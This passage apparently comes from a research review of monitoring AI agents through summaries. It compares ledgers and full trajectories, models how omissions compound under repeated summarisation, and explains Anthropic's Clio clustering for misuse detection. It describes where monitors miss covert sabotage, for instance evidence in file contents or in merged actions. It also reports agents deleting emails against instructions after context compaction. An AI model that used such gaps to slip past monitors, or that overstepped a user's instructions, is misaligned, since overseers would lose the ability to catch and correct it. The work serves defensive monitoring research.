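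A reader could also score well by judging general suspiciousness and ignoring the rule. To check for this, the researchers made 50 pairs of rules in which a small edit reversed the correct verdict on the same trajectory. In some pairs, one rule set the spending limit a cent above the largest purchase and the other set it a cent below. The 12B model judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs when it read narrative ledgers and 60% when it read full trajectories. But when the edit should have made no difference, it was right on both versions in 74% of pairs with ledgers and 86% with full trajectories.

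The researchers also measured recall, choosing thresholds on half of the SHADE-Arena data to allow a false-positive rate of at most 10% and testing them on the other half. The ledger reader caught 60% of the violations of combined rules, the 31B model caught 45%, and the 12B model with full trajectories caught 6%. The ledger reader's false-positive rate in this test was about 5%, so most of its flags would be false if violations were rare.

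All these comparisons involve explicit rules. Ledgers did less well when the reader had to detect covert sabotage from one fixed description of it. On SHADE-Arena, readers of the structured ledger reached an AUC of only 0.560, while full trajectories gave 0.680 for the 12B model and 0.751 for the 31B model. But in a set of artificial calendar tasks, ledgers did better than full trajectories for the 12B model, though not for the 31B model. Looking for harm that nobody has specified is more like the sabotage test than the test with explicit rules, so a provider doing this has less reason to expect a ledger to help.

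### How many checks pay for a ledger

One check of a SHADE-Arena ledger takes about 2,100 tokens, against 30,000 for the full trajectory. But the writer must first read the whole trajectory, so a ledger saves tokens only if the organisation uses it more than once. Let c_W be the cost of writing the ledger, c_x the average cost of checking one rule against the full trajectory, and c_ℓ the average cost of checking it against the ledger. For k rules, the ledger costs c_W + k·c_ℓ and rereading costs k·c_x. The ledger is cheaper when

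k > c_W / (c_x − c_ℓ)

On SHADE-Arena, the writer read and generated about 31,900 tokens per trajectory to produce the ledger. Each later check then saved about 28,000 tokens, so the ledger reduced total token use from the second rule onward. Checking eight rules took about 49,000 tokens with a ledger, roughly a fifth of the 240,000 needed without one. The saving is smaller for short trajectories. On τ²-bench, writing the ledger took about 5,300 tokens and each check saved about 2,200, so the ledger reduced the total only from the third rule onward.

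The formula assumes that the rules arrive one at a time. An organisation that knows all its rules from the start can have a model check them in one reading. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into a single prompt on the calendar tasks, rereading cost about as much as using ledgers and was about as accurate. The formula also counts all tokens equally, although providers usually charge more for text a model generates than for text it reads. If a generated token costs four times as much, the break-even point on τ²-bench moves from three rules to five.

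### Merged actions and missing amounts

To find out what the ledgers had lost, Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 successful actions from 100 SHADE-Arena trajectories, each involving a recipient, an amount, or a file or record name. That detail appeared beside its action in 71% of cases in narrative ledgers, but only 30% in structured ones. That second figure rose to 57% after the researchers trained the model that wrote them further on ledgers by a Claude model.

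Most of the losses occurred because the writer merged repeated actions into a count. In one trajectory the agent made ten purchases, and the structured ledger covered them all in a single line, without the amount. The line was accurate, but nobody could tell from it whether the agent had exceeded a spending limit. A person who rated it for completeness, as Anthropic's staff did with interaction summaries, might well have considered the omission minor. The prompt had asked for the exact parameters of every action, so telling a writer to keep such details is not enough.

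Merging actions in a summary makes violations hardest to detect when the rules concern totals, individual amounts or particular recipients. It matters less for detecting a click farm, where the number of actions is the evidence.

A ledger can also keep a detail but separate it from the action it belongs to. Narrative ledgers included the recipient, amount or file somewhere in the text for 78% of the actions, but placed it beside the action for 71%. If an address appears in one paragraph and a sent email in another, the reader has to guess whether the email went to that address.

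Checking a spending rule requires both the amounts and the ability to add them. In 101 of the τ-bench trajectories, the agent completed a charge or refund, and the reader model had to judge whether the total exceeded $100. The 12B model's AUC was 0.596 with structured ledgers, 0.751 with narrative ledgers and 0.754 with the full trajectories. The 31B model reached 0.940 with the full trajectories. The full trajectories therefore contained the evidence, but the 12B model could not use it well in any of the three forms.

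The narrative ledger scored 0.965 on a similar $100 rule in SHADE-Arena, but a reader could do very well on that rule just by noticing that the agent had paid for something. Of the 31 trajectories in which the agent used a payment tool, 28 broke the rule.

Ordinary summaries lost more than either kind of ledger. When the same writer was asked for a concise factual summary, the reader's AUC on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules was 0.743, compared with 0.865 for structured ledgers and 0.882 for narrative ones. Limiting narrative ledgers to 1,600 tokens made 61 of 100 break off in the middle of an action and lowered the AUC to 0.818. A general-purpose text-shortening program reduced the AUC to 0.513, close to chance, when it cut each trajectory to the length of a structured ledger.

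Invented details seem to have been a smaller problem than omitted ones. An automatic check searched the original trajectories for the names, amounts, addresses and similar values in the narrative ledgers, and found 82% of them. It did not find about 1,800, most of them names. The researchers looked at ten of these and found that the checker was wrong about all ten, but ten is a small sample.

### Evidence in files, messages and the user's own actions

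Ledgers performed worst, relative to the full log, when the evidence lay outside the list of actions. On 159 trajectories from a version of SHADE-Arena in which agents operate a computer, the 12B model's AUC was 0.896 with the full trajectory, 0.770 with the narrative ledger and 0.743 with the structured one. File contents and command outputs made up 14,000 to 15,000 of the roughly 16,800 tokens in these logs, and a ledger of about 2,000 tokens could keep very little of them. Adding the raw record of state-changing actions to the structured ledger raised the AUC to 0.855, but the model then had to read 14,900 tokens per check, which removed most of the saving.

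The writer caused only some of this loss. The researchers read 20 attacks that the 12B model had caught from the full log but missed from the structured ledger. In eight cases, the ledger left out the evidence, such as a falsified salary or a hidden list of debtors. In six, the reader missed evidence that was in the ledger, including a salary change stated word for word in one case. The other six had different causes; in one, the writer had recorded a false figure as something the user had asked for.

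A summary can also easily lose what a message says. A ledger may record that the agent emailed a colleague about a meeting but omit that the email contained a third person's home address. The researchers tested two rules that can depend on such details. One prohibits sending someone's private information to anyone else, and the other prohibits transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. The average AUC was 0.559 for narrative ledgers, close to chance, and 0.685 when the same model read the full trajectory. When reading ledgers, the model gave the lowest suspicion score to most trajectories, including 36 of the 43 that broke the privacy rule. For these two rules, two Claude models labelled the trajectories and a researcher settled their disagreements, so the labels are less certain than those from scripts.

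Applying the rule on unrequested transactions requires a record of what the user asked for. The prompt for narrative ledgers instructed the writer to describe the agent's actions but did not explicitly mention the user's request. As a result, a ledger can describe a purchase the user ordered in the same words as one the agent made on its own initiative.

Ledgers can also leave it unclear who did something. In τ²-bench, the customer has tools too and can change settings on the phone. By the researchers' approximate count, 237 of 300 narrative ledgers mentioned at least one of the customer's actions without attributing it to the customer. This caused false alarms for a rule that forbade the agent to enable roaming. The agent complied with the rule in 261 trajectories. In 14 of these, the ledger mentioned the customer's change to the roaming setting without attributing it to the customer, and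 the reader flagged 12 of the 14. It flagged none of the other 247.

Some of these omissions look easy to fix. A prompt could require the writer to name the actor and quote the user's request, and Nagarajan and colleagues recommend recording both. File contents are harder, because a ledger that kept all of them would be as long as the log. The writer has to choose which contents to keep, and may leave out a detail that a later rule depends on, such as the salary in row 40 of a spreadsheet.

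If the writer leaves a fact out, no later check of that ledger will reveal it. The researchers therefore advise organisations to keep the raw record alongside the ledger and have a person consult the raw record before any serious decision. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger, and such an agent might cause larger losses than those they measured.

### Extraction by fixed rules

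A provider can avoid a writer's judgement altogether by having a script list every tool call with its identifiers. The researchers' script went through each log in order and copied the tool names, email addresses, amounts, account numbers, file paths and dates it recognised. Such a script doesn't merge ten purchases into one line, although this one did shorten its list when it exceeded a set length. Because the script uses no model, checking seven rules on τ-bench took only the reader's 3,100 tokens, compared with 13,700 for writing and reading a narrative ledger.

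For rules about a single action, the extracted list was the best record on both customer-service benchmarks, scoring 0.963 on τ-bench and 0.994 on τ²-bench. The τ-bench comparison is not quite fair, because the script had access to the arguments of every tool call (the details the agent entered), while the writer's version of the log lacked the tool calls for half the trajectories. On τ²-bench, the writer did receive the calls as text, and the script still scored slightly higher.

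On SHADE-Arena, whose logs do not store the arguments, the extracted list scored 0.802 on single-action rules, well below the narrative ledger's 0.882. A script can copy only what the log contains in a form the script recognises, while a model can sometimes reconstruct the missing details from the surrounding text.

The list also omitted the user's messages, so the reader could not compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. On SHADE-Arena's rule against emailing recipients the user had not mentioned, the AUC was 0.480, no better than guessing. Including the user's messages would allow that comparison but make the list longer. The list did about as badly, at 0.496, on τ-bench's two combined rules, which concern the number of orders the agent changed and the total it charged or refunded. The researchers mention the missing messages there too, but neither rule obviously depends on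 them, so part of that failure remains unexplained.

### Hierarchical summaries of short computer tasks

The ledgers' poor results on computer use seem to conflict with *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, in which hierarchical summarisation helped monitors catch more malicious tasks. That study introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark whose main part is 52 harmful tasks for an agent on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. Monitors that judged the agent's actions step by step typically caught between 65% and 85% of these tasks. Switching to the two-stage method of Sumers and colleagues improved detection by up to 13%.

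The improvement is based on few cases. The researchers show it for one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, and two monitors, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newer monitor gained more. With step-by-step monitoring, the Claude 4 monitor caught 40 of the 52 tasks. A 13% gain would mean catching about seven more if it is measured in percentage points, or about five more if it is relative. The agent attempted each task only once, so repeating the experiment could produce a noticeably different figure.

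The runs were also short. Agents could take at most 15 steps, and most finished within 8 to 10. A model can summarise ten steps without leaving much out, so the experiment hardly tests what gets left out when a long trajectory has to fit into a few hundred tokens.

The study measured only recall, so its figures would also have risen if reading summaries simply made the monitors more suspicious of every run. The researchers created harmless versions of the tasks and could have used them to count false alarms, but instead used them to find out whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at harmful tasks because it refused or because it lacked the skill.

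The two studies may also disagree less than they appear to. CUAHarm compared summaries with a monitor that judged one step at a time, while the ledgers were compared with a model that read the whole trajectory at once. The type of harm also differed. In CUAHarm the user asks for something malicious and the agent's whole run serves that purpose, so almost any summary should reveal the harm. In the SHADE-Arena trajectories the agent does honest work and adds a covert side task, which may leave traces in one line of a file. "The agent disabled the firewall" is enough to flag a CUAHarm task, but "the agent updated the payroll spreadsheet" describes both an honest run and one in which the agent falsified a salary.

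## How omissions accumulate when summaries are summarised again

In the tests by Nagarajan and colleagues, a model summarised each trajectory once, so details could be lost at only one step. When there are too many summaries to read at once, a model has to summarise those too, and each round can omit details that the previous one kept.

### Trees and running summaries

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to summarise a text that is too long for the model's context window. Both begin by cutting the text into segments that fit.

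In a tree, the model summarises each segment separately, then merges neighbouring summaries in groups, repeating the merging until one summary is left. Wu and colleagues summarised novels this way, and Anthropic's computer-use monitor is a tree with two levels. For a running summary, the model summarises the first segment, then reads each later segment in order together with the current summary and writes an updated one. Whenever the summary exceeds a set length, the model also shortens it.

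Agents keep running summaries of their own work through compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents have a model write these summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is the agent's only record of the steps it covers and the input for the next summary.

### A trajectory of twelve segments

Take an invented trajectory in which an agent does office work for a small firm. Four of its twelve segments matter.

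| Segment | What the agent does | How it looks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Copies the payroll file into a folder called "temp" | A backup |
| 4 | Replaces a supplier's bank details with those in an unverified email | Record-keeping |
| 5 | Pays the supplier's invoice for $9,000 | A normal payment |
| 11 | Makes the "temp" folder public so that a designer can download a logo | File sharing |

The agent has sent $9,000 to a fraudster, but the evidence is split between segments 4 and 5. It has also published everyone's salary through a copy that was harmless until segment 11.

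Suppose a tree merges the segment summaries in groups of four, then merges the three results. Segments 4 and 5 fall into different groups. One group's summary might say that the agent updated supplier records, and the next that it paid outstanding invoices, leaving the final merge with no detail that links the two steps. If the first group had included segment 5, the model would have merged the summaries of both steps together. Chang and colleagues give the model earlier merged summaries as context when it merges the next group, but here that would help only if those summaries still mentioned the bank details.

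A running summary works better for the payment, because the model reads the payment in full at segment 5, alongside a summary it has just updated with segment 4. It works less well for the payroll file. The copy must be included in the summary at segment 2 and kept through eight updates before the model reads segment 11, and nothing in segments 3 to 10 suggests that it matters.

*KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents' working memory, states this problem formally. Let C(H) be the condensed version of a history H. Because C discards information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same condensed version, C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose the "temp" folder contains the payroll file in H₁ and only logos in H₂. If both histories condense to "the agent tidied some files and shared a folder", a reader cannot tell from the summary which one occurred. A longer summary makes this less likely, but it can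 still happen.

Steps that can be understood only by reading a distant part of the transcript are common. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the step that caused an agent to fail at its task. In customer-service trajectories, 52.4% of these decisive errors conflicted with the task instructions, and another 46.3% conflicted with something earlier in the trajectory, such as a tool result. A model that read only the step would have lacked the evidence to identify almost all of them. These errors were task failures rather than harms, but a monitor that summarises segments separately has the same problem. Attaching the user's instructions to every segment would partly solve it and take little extra compute.

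### The odds that a harm survives

A toy model shows how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a harm appears in m interactions, the record passes through L levels of summarising, and each appearance survives each level with probability q, independently of the others. One appearance reaches the top with probability q^L. All m disappear with probability (1 − q^L)^m, so the probability that at least one survives is

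P = 1 − (1 − q^L)^m

With q = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Levels | 1 appearance | 2 appearances | 5 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.9998 |
| L = 3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| L = 12 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Repeated acts are more likely than single acts to survive summarisation. After two levels, a click farm's 270 clicks are certain to leave some trace in the summary, while a single attempt to buy chemicals for a bomb has almost a one-in-five chance of being omitted.

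A trace may not be enough, however, because a single surviving click doesn't reveal a pattern. The click farm would be detectable because about 219 of its 270 clicks would survive two levels of summarisation on average, and they would still dominate the account. Other patterns are more fragile. If an agent splits a forbidden payment into five small ones and the reader needs all five to see that the total breaks a limit, the probability that all five survive is 0.81⁵, or about 0.35, compared with 0.81 for a single act.

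A tree summarises every segment the same number of times. In a running summary of twelve segments, the first segment is summarised twelve times and the last only once. A single act at a random point in the transcript has, on average, a 0.54 probability of surviving into the final running summary, compared with 0.73 for a three-level tree.

The comparison changes when a monitor has to connect two steps. For the fraudulent payment, a running summary has to keep the bank details through one writing (a 0.90 chance), while the tree has to keep both steps through two levels each before they appear in the same summary (0.66). For the payroll file, the running summary has to keep the copy through nine writings (0.39), and the tree's chance is still 0.66. Running summaries probably do better than these numbers suggest, since a model that updates a short summary with room to spare has little reason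 to cut anything. Both methods do worse if the detail looks trivial.

### Omissions that repeat themselves

The formula assumes that each appearance takes its chances separately, but summarisers have habits. A model that leaves out tool outputs leaves out all of them, and a harm that shows in fifty tool outputs is then as invisible as a harm that shows in one. If r is the probability that the summariser drops a whole kind of content, the formula becomes

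P = (1 − r)[1 − (1 − q^L)^m]

P cannot exceed 1 − r, however large m grows. With r = 0.3, even a thousand repetitions leave at least a 30% chance of missing the harm.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted a user instruction that should have governed everything afterwards, such as to draft emails but never send them, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. Models then compacted the histories, and on average only 17% of the instructions survived.

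Repeating an instruction helped it survive, but most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions, and it levelled off at around 30. The researchers tested one summariser on ordinary chats, where a single mention at the start had survived only 1.3% of the time. If thirty mentions had each survived independently at that rate, the chance of keeping at least one would have been about 32% and still rising with each repetition. The plateau suggests that the summariser tended to keep or drop the instruction as a whole, although mentions near the end of a history also survive more often, which makes the comparison less reliable.

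Other omissions in the study also look habitual. Instructions about how to work, as opposed to what to produce, generally survived least. One summariser kept 36% of the instructions in agent logs but none of the 750 in the chats, even though its prompt had a heading for the user's constraints. The chat task was unusually hard because the researchers had built each history by joining more than a hundred conversations.

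Summarisers also tend to lose the details that decide whether an agent broke a rule. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression discards exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a system that answered 1,540 questions about long conversations from summaries alone made 378 errors. The summaries omitted the answer in 41.3% of these errors, and in another 28.8% they kept the topic but lost the relevant name or value. The ledgers that merged ten purchases into one line show the same tendency. The 98% completeness rating of Anthropic's interaction summaries is therefore unsuitable as q in the formula, because the remaining 2% could mostly be omissions of one kind.

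Some of the loss is random. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that what a model keeps varies between runs, and varies more as the context gets longer. A provider could therefore summarise each segment twice and keep both versions, which would recover some of the details omitted at random. But two runs of the same model with the same prompt would still both miss the kinds of detail that the model tends to leave out.

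The value of q also depends on how much text a model condenses at once. When Wang and colleagues increased the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries barely grew, so at 100,000 tokens they were on average 182 times shorter than their source. On agent logs of 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept about 90% of instructions, and the share fell as the logs lengthened.

Shorter segments help, but they require more rounds. One summariser kept an instruction from the start of an agent log 36% of the time at 100,000 tokens and 59% at 50,000. Covering the longer log in steps of 50,000 takes two compactions. If the second kept the surviving instruction less than 61% of the time, the two together would preserve it less often than a single compaction of the whole log. The researchers measured only single compactions, so their data don't show which arrangement loses less.

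### Evidence from books and court documents

Most direct comparisons of trees with running summaries come from research on long documents. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4, now long superseded, to summarise 100 newly published books by both methods. The books averaged 190,000 tokens. Four annotators marked every passage that confused them, 840 in the running summaries and 353 in the tree summaries. Omissions were the most frequent problem. The running summaries mentioned a person, object or place without enough explanation 7.3 times per 100 sentences, compared with 3.7 times in the tree summaries.

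These figures favour trees, but they measure only coherence. The annotators never saw the books, so a summary could omit a murder and still score perfectly if the omission left no visible gap. For monitoring, detail matters more than coherence, and the annotators preferred the level of detail in the running summaries in 83% of comparisons, against 11% for the trees. Running summaries may even have attracted more complaints because they mentioned more.

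Running summaries seem to have more problems when they are updated more often. Chang and colleagues also used an automatic measure, the percentage of sentences with no detected problem. For Claude 2's running summaries, this rose from 78.6 to 90.9 when the segments grew from 2,048 tokens to 88,000, which cuts the number of segments in an average book from about 93 to three. The tree summaries stayed at about 91. Larger segments have other advantages too, so reduced accumulation of errors explains at most part of the gain. Larger segments also did not prevent omissions. Claude 2 with large segments left the first generation's entire story out of its summary of a novel about several generations of a family.

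Later work examined the false claims that models add to summaries. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that merging can amplify these claims. If a segment summary contains one, the model that merges it has no source to check it against and may well build on it. They addressed this by supplying passages from the original alongside the summaries at each merge. They tested it with Llama 3.1 models on books and US court documents of more than 100,000 tokens, and checked the claims about one novel by hand.

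| What the model merged | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Absent from the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Summaries and original passages | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Original passages only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The first two rows could each be based on as few as 22 claims, in which case the improvement is three claims. Automatic comparisons with expert-written summaries also show gains, of a few points at most. Ou and Lapata did not test running summaries.

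It isn't clear which sort of error is more common. In that novel, contradictions outnumbered inventions under ordinary merging. But *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which averaged results from six summarisers of book-length texts, classed 95% of the factual errors as invented content and 5% as misstatements of the source. Either sort could make a monitor raise a false alarm or miss a violation. For example, an invented threat could lead to an innocent customer losing their account, and an invented approval ("the user confirmed the payment") could hide a violation.

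Training could make invention worse if a provider rewards a summariser whenever its reader reaches the right verdict. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to write running summaries, argues that a reward for usefulness alone can teach a model to write plausible text that predicts the answer but has no basis in the history. Such a summariser might learn to call a user "evasive" whenever it detects signs of fraud. The verdicts would improve, but reviewers would search for evasions that never took place. The paper proposes a second reward for summaries that depend closely on their input. But the input to a running summary includes the previous summary, so an invention in one summary could still pass to the next.

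Kale and colleagues (2026) report that combining tree and running summaries helped weaker models monitor stronger agents.

### Evidence from agents that summarise their own past

Newer measurements of repeated summarising concern agents that act rather than monitors. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) gave agents different kinds of memory and tested them over 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all. The two memories that kept rewriting a summary lost between 22% and 97% of the facts by the last session, depending on the model. Memories that stored the raw history lost none, although the agents often failed to find the right fact in them. A newer model did not always lose fewer facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 60% with one of the rewriting memories and 88% with the other, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, lost 22% and 30%.

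Lost instructions can lead directly to harm. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, but to delete nothing until told. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and the instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those.

After a compaction, the agent's prompt contains the summary in place of the earlier history. A monitor that read only that prompt and the agent's reply would see an agent tidying an inbox, with no sign that the user had forbidden it. An interaction summary from late in a long session can therefore be a summary of an earlier summary, which a model wrote in order to continue the task. The provider may not have counted this extra level in L.

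Compaction can disrupt an agent's work even when the agent can look up the lost facts again. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can retrieve earlier information. On its first action after a compaction, the agent made 0.108 more blocked or erroneous attempts on average than when it kept the recent steps in full, and it repeated more of what it had already done.

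The agent seemed to lose track of its progress. Min and colleagues compared its choices at the last decision of each run, when it should normally have finished. Under the tightest context limit, it ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it worked from a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when it had only the most recent steps verbatim. The researchers suggest that a summary can list the right facts and still make it harder for the agent to tell what it has finished and what remains. They also say that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of missing information from that of a distorted picture of progress, or of a failure to use information that the summary kept.

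That study did not test monitors, but a monitor also depends on the order of events. Suppose a summary keeps the facts that the user told the agent to stop and that the agent deleted 40 files, but omits which came first. The monitor then cannot tell whether the agent disobeyed.

One way to limit accumulated losses is to keep some facts out of the rewriting. Wang and colleagues first added a line to the prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction. This raised their survival rate in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. Then they had a small model read only the user's messages and add each lasting instruction to a separate list, which compaction did not alter. The list retained 90.3% of these instructions.

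*ConCise* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions through several rounds of searching, gives the theoretical reason why omissions accumulate. The data-processing inequality applies to each rewrite of a running summary, so losses add up unless a later search finds the lost information again. If the system instead adds each finding to a list and never rewrites it, every finding is written only once, so L stays at 1. A monitor could do the same for payments, recipients and the user's instructions. The list would grow with the record, however, so the provider would have to decide in advance which kinds of fact to include.

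## Grouping many conversations to find patterns of misuse

A provider has to compare conversations from different users to see that many accounts are doing the same thing, which a summary of one account cannot show. Clio makes this kind of comparison, and Tamkin and colleagues described each step of its method in December 2024.

### Facets and embeddings

Clio usually starts with a random sample of conversations and extracts several facets from each. Ordinary software can extract simple facets, such as the number of turns. For facets that require reading, a small model answers a question, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences. Its prompt includes instructions to omit names and other identifying details, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and to be specific about anything harmful. One facet is a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (for example,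 an explicit threat of violence).

The facet used for clustering determines which patterns can show up. Grouping by request puts together users who want the same thing, while grouping by prompting style puts together users who write to the model in the same way. For example, if a spam operation uses one template to request articles on a hundred subjects, its conversations might scatter across a hundred clusters when grouped by request but form a single cluster when grouped by prompting style.

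Next, an embedding model turns each short description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Clio's embeddings have 768 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Descriptions with similar meanings should lie close together, even if they share few words. For instance, "fix a broken dishwasher" should be near "repair a washing machine" and far from "write a sonnet".

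### How k-means can misplace a fraud

Clio groups the points with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides them into k clusters, where the analyst chooses k. Each cluster has a centre, which is the average of its points. The algorithm tries to make the following total as small as possible, where x is a point and μ(x) is the centre of the cluster that contains it:

Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

K-means begins with k provisional centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. Then it moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster.

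Here are six invented conversations, with embeddings of two numbers instead of 768.

| Conversation | Request | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a reminder about an unpaid invoice | (8, 1) |
| B | Write an email confirming a payment date | (9, 2) |
| C | Write an email announcing new bank details | (7, 3) |
| D | Suggest a dinner with lentils | (1, 8) |
| E | Convert a cake recipe to metric units | (2, 9) |
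| F | Plan a week of packed lunches | (3, 7) |

In conversation C, the user is committing fraud by impersonating a supplier so that its customers will pay their invoices into the user's account, but the description omits this.

With k = 2 and A and C as the first centres, B joins A in the first round, and the three cooking requests join C because they are further from A. The centres move to (8.5, 1.5) and (3.25, 6.75). C is now closer to the first centre, so it switches clusters in the second round, and after that nothing changes. The fraud ends up in a cluster with two honest emails, under a title such as "Write business emails about payments".

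A larger k would not necessarily separate the fraud. With three clusters, k-means can reduce the total from 8 to 5 by giving the fraud its own cluster, but separating the packed lunches instead gives the same reduction. K-means uses only distances, so harm affects the result only if the embedding reflects it.

Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though kinds of conversation overlap. They choose the number of clusters, k, based on the sample size, and it can be many thousands. For security reasons, they do not publish the exact values.

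### Titles, hierarchy and map

A more capable model gives each cluster a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. It reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. It does not reread the conversations, so a title, like a usage summary, is a summary of summaries.

Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It computes an embedding for each cluster's title and description and uses k-means again to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. A model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood and merges duplicates across neighbourhoods. The model then assigns each cluster to the category that fits best and renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats the process until it reaches the desired number of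 top-level categories. In one example from a public collection of chats, Clio put a request for a caption to promote a video in a cluster of social media captions, which it grouped under social media content and then under digital marketing.

Analysts can explore the result as a tree or as a map. To draw the map, another algorithm reduces the 768 coordinates to two. Analysts can colour it by any facet, such as the language or the concern score. An analyst might zoom in on the writing clusters, notice a large one of formulaic content for search engines, and send it for review. Most analysts see only the titles, descriptions and statistics, but a few authorised safety staff can open the conversations.

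### What the accuracy tests measured

To test Clio as a whole, Tamkin and colleagues had a model generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the categories. The researchers then gave Clio the 20 category names and had it assign each cluster to one. It placed 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

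Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute some of the drop to the models' tendency to avoid such material, which affected Clio's descriptions and the quality of the test conversations. Some of the categories also overlapped.

Neither figure measures recall for harm. The tests covered common topics, with an average of about 1,000 conversations in each category, while a serious harm may appear in only a handful of conversations in a million. Clio also processed the harmful set separately, so the 84% reflects how well it distinguished harmful topics from one another, not harmful conversations from harmless ones. A conversation's topic also often doesn't show whether it is harmful. If the fraudulent email about bank details had been in the first test, Clio could have filed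 it under business correspondence and been marked correct.

When Clio generated its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but some were too broad to be useful. For example, it put many of the questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered technical troubleshooting.

The team also checked individual stages by hand. Raters judged 200 summaries, half from random conversations and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They found 93% of the summaries of random conversations accurate, and 98% of the summaries of flagged ones. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations about several topics left out some of the user's requests. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is the right bias for monitoring.

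Raters also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters of random conversations and 96% of the clusters of flagged ones. Inaccurate titles for flagged content most often described the type of harm too generically.

Extracting facets makes up $45.00 of the estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, because it is the only stage in which a model reads every conversation. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At the same prices, 100,000 agent trajectories of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $1,270. This is still cheap, but a two-sentence description would omit far more of a trajectory than of a short chat.

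### What Anthropic's safety staff found

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes that protect privacy in its other studies, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse found this way.

Tamkin and colleagues report that a network of automated accounts, discovered in late September 2024, used similar prompts to produce spam. The accounts' requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic appeared in one large cluster. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination did, and the company removed the accounts.

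In another cluster, many accounts had used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content but does not usually ban an account for one violation. It banned these because they were acting together. The third discovery began with heavy traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

In all three cases, Anthropic staff investigated the accounts before acting, rather than banning them automatically based on Clio's output. All three schemes produced heavy traffic, and at least the first two involved near-identical requests, which are the easiest for k-means to group. The number of smaller or more varied schemes that went unnoticed is unknown.

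Filtering a sample before clustering it can make a less common harm easier to find. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model judge whether each conversation related, even loosely, to American politics or voting, and ran Clio on those that did. Most of the accounts Anthropic removed as a result had been producing general campaign material, which its rules prohibit. After launching computer use, it similarly clustered only conversations in which Claude had operated a computer.

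Filtering conversations by topic before clustering them can make rare misuse easier to find. Suppose users ask for fake messages from political candidates in 200 of a million conversations, and the average cluster holds 1,000 conversations. Even if all 200 landed in one cluster of that size, they would make up only a fifth of it. If the filter leaves 20,000 political conversations and the average cluster holds 100, the same 200 could fill two clusters. But the filter works only if staff already know roughly which topics to check.

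### Comparing clusters with classifier flags

Clio can also help check a provider's ordinary classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model give a concern score to each of 500,000 conversations from late October and early November 2024. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was r = 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

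The disagreements were more useful than the overall figure. Clusters with many flags but low concern scores suggested false positives. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information. They had also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networks, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Clusters with high concern scores but few classifier flags suggested false negatives. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused requests that the classifiers missed, so users did not necessarily obtain the content.

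For this comparison, the researchers treated the concern scores as correct. They supported this with a check on the same 200 conversations, in which the model's ranking correlated with human raters' at 0.84. But if the scoring model and the classifiers both miss a harm, the comparison shows no disagreement. Such shared errors are plausible, since Anthropic says its classifiers are themselves Claude models.

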